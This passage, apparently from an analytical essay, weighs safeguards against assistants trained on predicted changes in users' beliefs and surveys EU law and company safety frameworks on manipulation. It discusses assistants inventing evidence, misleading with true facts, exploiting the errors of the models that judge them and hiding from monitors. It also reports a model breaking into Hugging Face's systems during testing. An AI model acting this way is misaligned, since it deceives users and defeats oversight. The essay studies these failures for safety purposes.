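A score based on the truth penalises an assistant for leaving users with false beliefs, and a limit on tactics penalises methods such as fabrication. Each catches some failures that the other misses. In the example of the user who wants to stop taking their blood pressure tablets, a penalty on the predicted change in belief favoured the vague answer. If the penalty applies only to movement away from the truth, neither answer is penalised and the clear one scores higher.

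However, the assistant could raise that score further by inventing a study in which every patient who stopped their tablets had a stroke within a month. A score for that one belief wouldn't penalize the invention, because it would move the user further towards the correct conclusion, but a rule against fabrication would prohibit it. A rule against false statements doesn't cover the claim that the fund has never had a losing year, which is true because the fund opened eight months ago. A truth-based score can still register the false belief about the fund's record that this claim gives the user.

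Both parts have some experimental support, from Abdulhai and colleagues' truth-based reward, Wei and colleagues' penalties, and the accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments. But these experiments were separate, and nobody appears to have trained an assistant on both scores together.

The combination still relies on models to judge what is true and what counts as a forbidden tactic, so the assistant can learn to exploit those models' mistakes. It is weakest on personal decisions, where an assistant can slant its advice using only true figures and permitted tactics.

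### Telling users when the system predicts influence

The system could attach a notice to a reply instead of blocking it. The best evidence for this comes from Smith and colleagues, but their notices exposed tactics that the assistant was actually using. A notice based on a belief forecast would often be wrong, and many of the correct notices would appear beside honest corrections. A patient who sees "this answer may be influencing you" beside good advice about their tablets could ignore the advice.

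A more useful notice would describe the reply rather than the predicted shift. For the volatile fund, the user might read that the answer relies on past returns and that the operator earns a commission. The user can act on that information, which remains true even if the forecast is wrong.

Another drawback of showing users the forecast is that it can change the outcome. Someone who reads that they are likely to change their mind may resist out of stubbornness, or may take the prediction as a hint about what sensible people conclude. A forecaster that only observes avoids this problem, so a developer who wants both protections should show users the reasons for concern but keep the forecast private.

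### What European law covers

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain practices that OpenAI's guidance for customers describes as presenting an unacceptable level of risk. One prohibition covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies when a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related prohibition covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

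Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort people's behavior, which partly avoids the question of whether an assistant has intentions. An assistant that learned to invent evidence for a ruinous investment could well fall under the ban. But the ban applies to selling, deploying or using a system, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A company could therefore train an assistant on predicted belief change without breaching Article 5. The ban also doesn't cover cases where a user comes to believe something false but makes no harmful decision.

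The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. For the most capable models, it treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign it agree to assess these risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, but they still choose the reward used in training.

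### How the companies treat manipulation

Of the three leading American developers, Google has the most specific rule. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe, large-scale harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

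Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so its rule is mainly about what outsiders might do with a capable model. The framework requires Google to reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, but not before using it internally or developing it further. It would therefore permit training a model on predicted belief change, although the model might then need stronger safeguards before release.

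OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion, and several models reached the "medium" level. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped evaluating models specifically for persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that the old framework's highest level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and argued that OpenAI should still act even if society also needs to respond.

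In May 2026, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation among its main risk categories, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in Europe and California. The document also serves as its public safety summary under the EU code. But OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The reasons reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) concern hacking, not persuasion. No rewritten version seems to have appeared yet.

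Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for persuasion. It treats manipulation as something a model might be inclined to do, and recommends that developers provide, among other things, evidence that models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Anthropic says the policy covers only catastrophic risks and that the company deals with other harms elsewhere, including in its usage policy.

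One of Anthropic's plans is the closest thing here to a check on the reward itself. The company intends to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training that conflicts with the public constitution for its Claude models. A reward for changing users' beliefs by any available means would be an obvious candidate for flagging, since the constitution tells Claude not to manipulate people. But this plan checks training against a general document, and the policy does not mention belief forecasts.

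Neither the EU's rules nor these frameworks appear to restrict training on predicted belief change. They focus mainly on what a model can do and how people use it after release. A rule on training could require developers to disclose whether they use any forecast of users' beliefs to reward a model or to choose between versions of it. An auditor could check the disclosure without deciding which replies were manipulative.

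### Which safeguards cover which failures

In the table, "tested" means the safeguard reduced the failure, or a similar one, in an experiment. "Argued" means there is a reasonable case that it would but no such experiment, and "absent" means the safeguard doesn't address the failure.

The evidence for several of the tested entries is limited. Path-specific objectives worked with a simulated news recommender, not an assistant. MONA's entries apply only to strategies that take more than one step, and its experiments didn't involve users' beliefs. Researchers have tested truth-based scores and limits on tactics only separately, and the successful notices to users didn't depend on forecasts. Keeping the monitor out of training is supported by an argument in every column because it stops the forecast from affecting the assistant at all, but developers then can't use the forecast to improve the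 assistant.

| Safeguard | Forecast becomes the target | Assistant exploits forecaster's errors | Accuracy reward favours influence | Restraint blocks honest information | Assistant hides from monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objectives | Argued | Absent | Tested | Argued | Absent |
| MONA | Argued | Tested | Argued | Absent | Tested |
| Scoring forecasts only on replies chosen elsewhere | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent | Absent |
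| Keeping the monitor out of training | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Held-out surveys | Absent | Argued | Argued | Absent | Argued |
| Truth-based scores with limits on tactics | Tested | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent |
| Telling users | Tested | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent |
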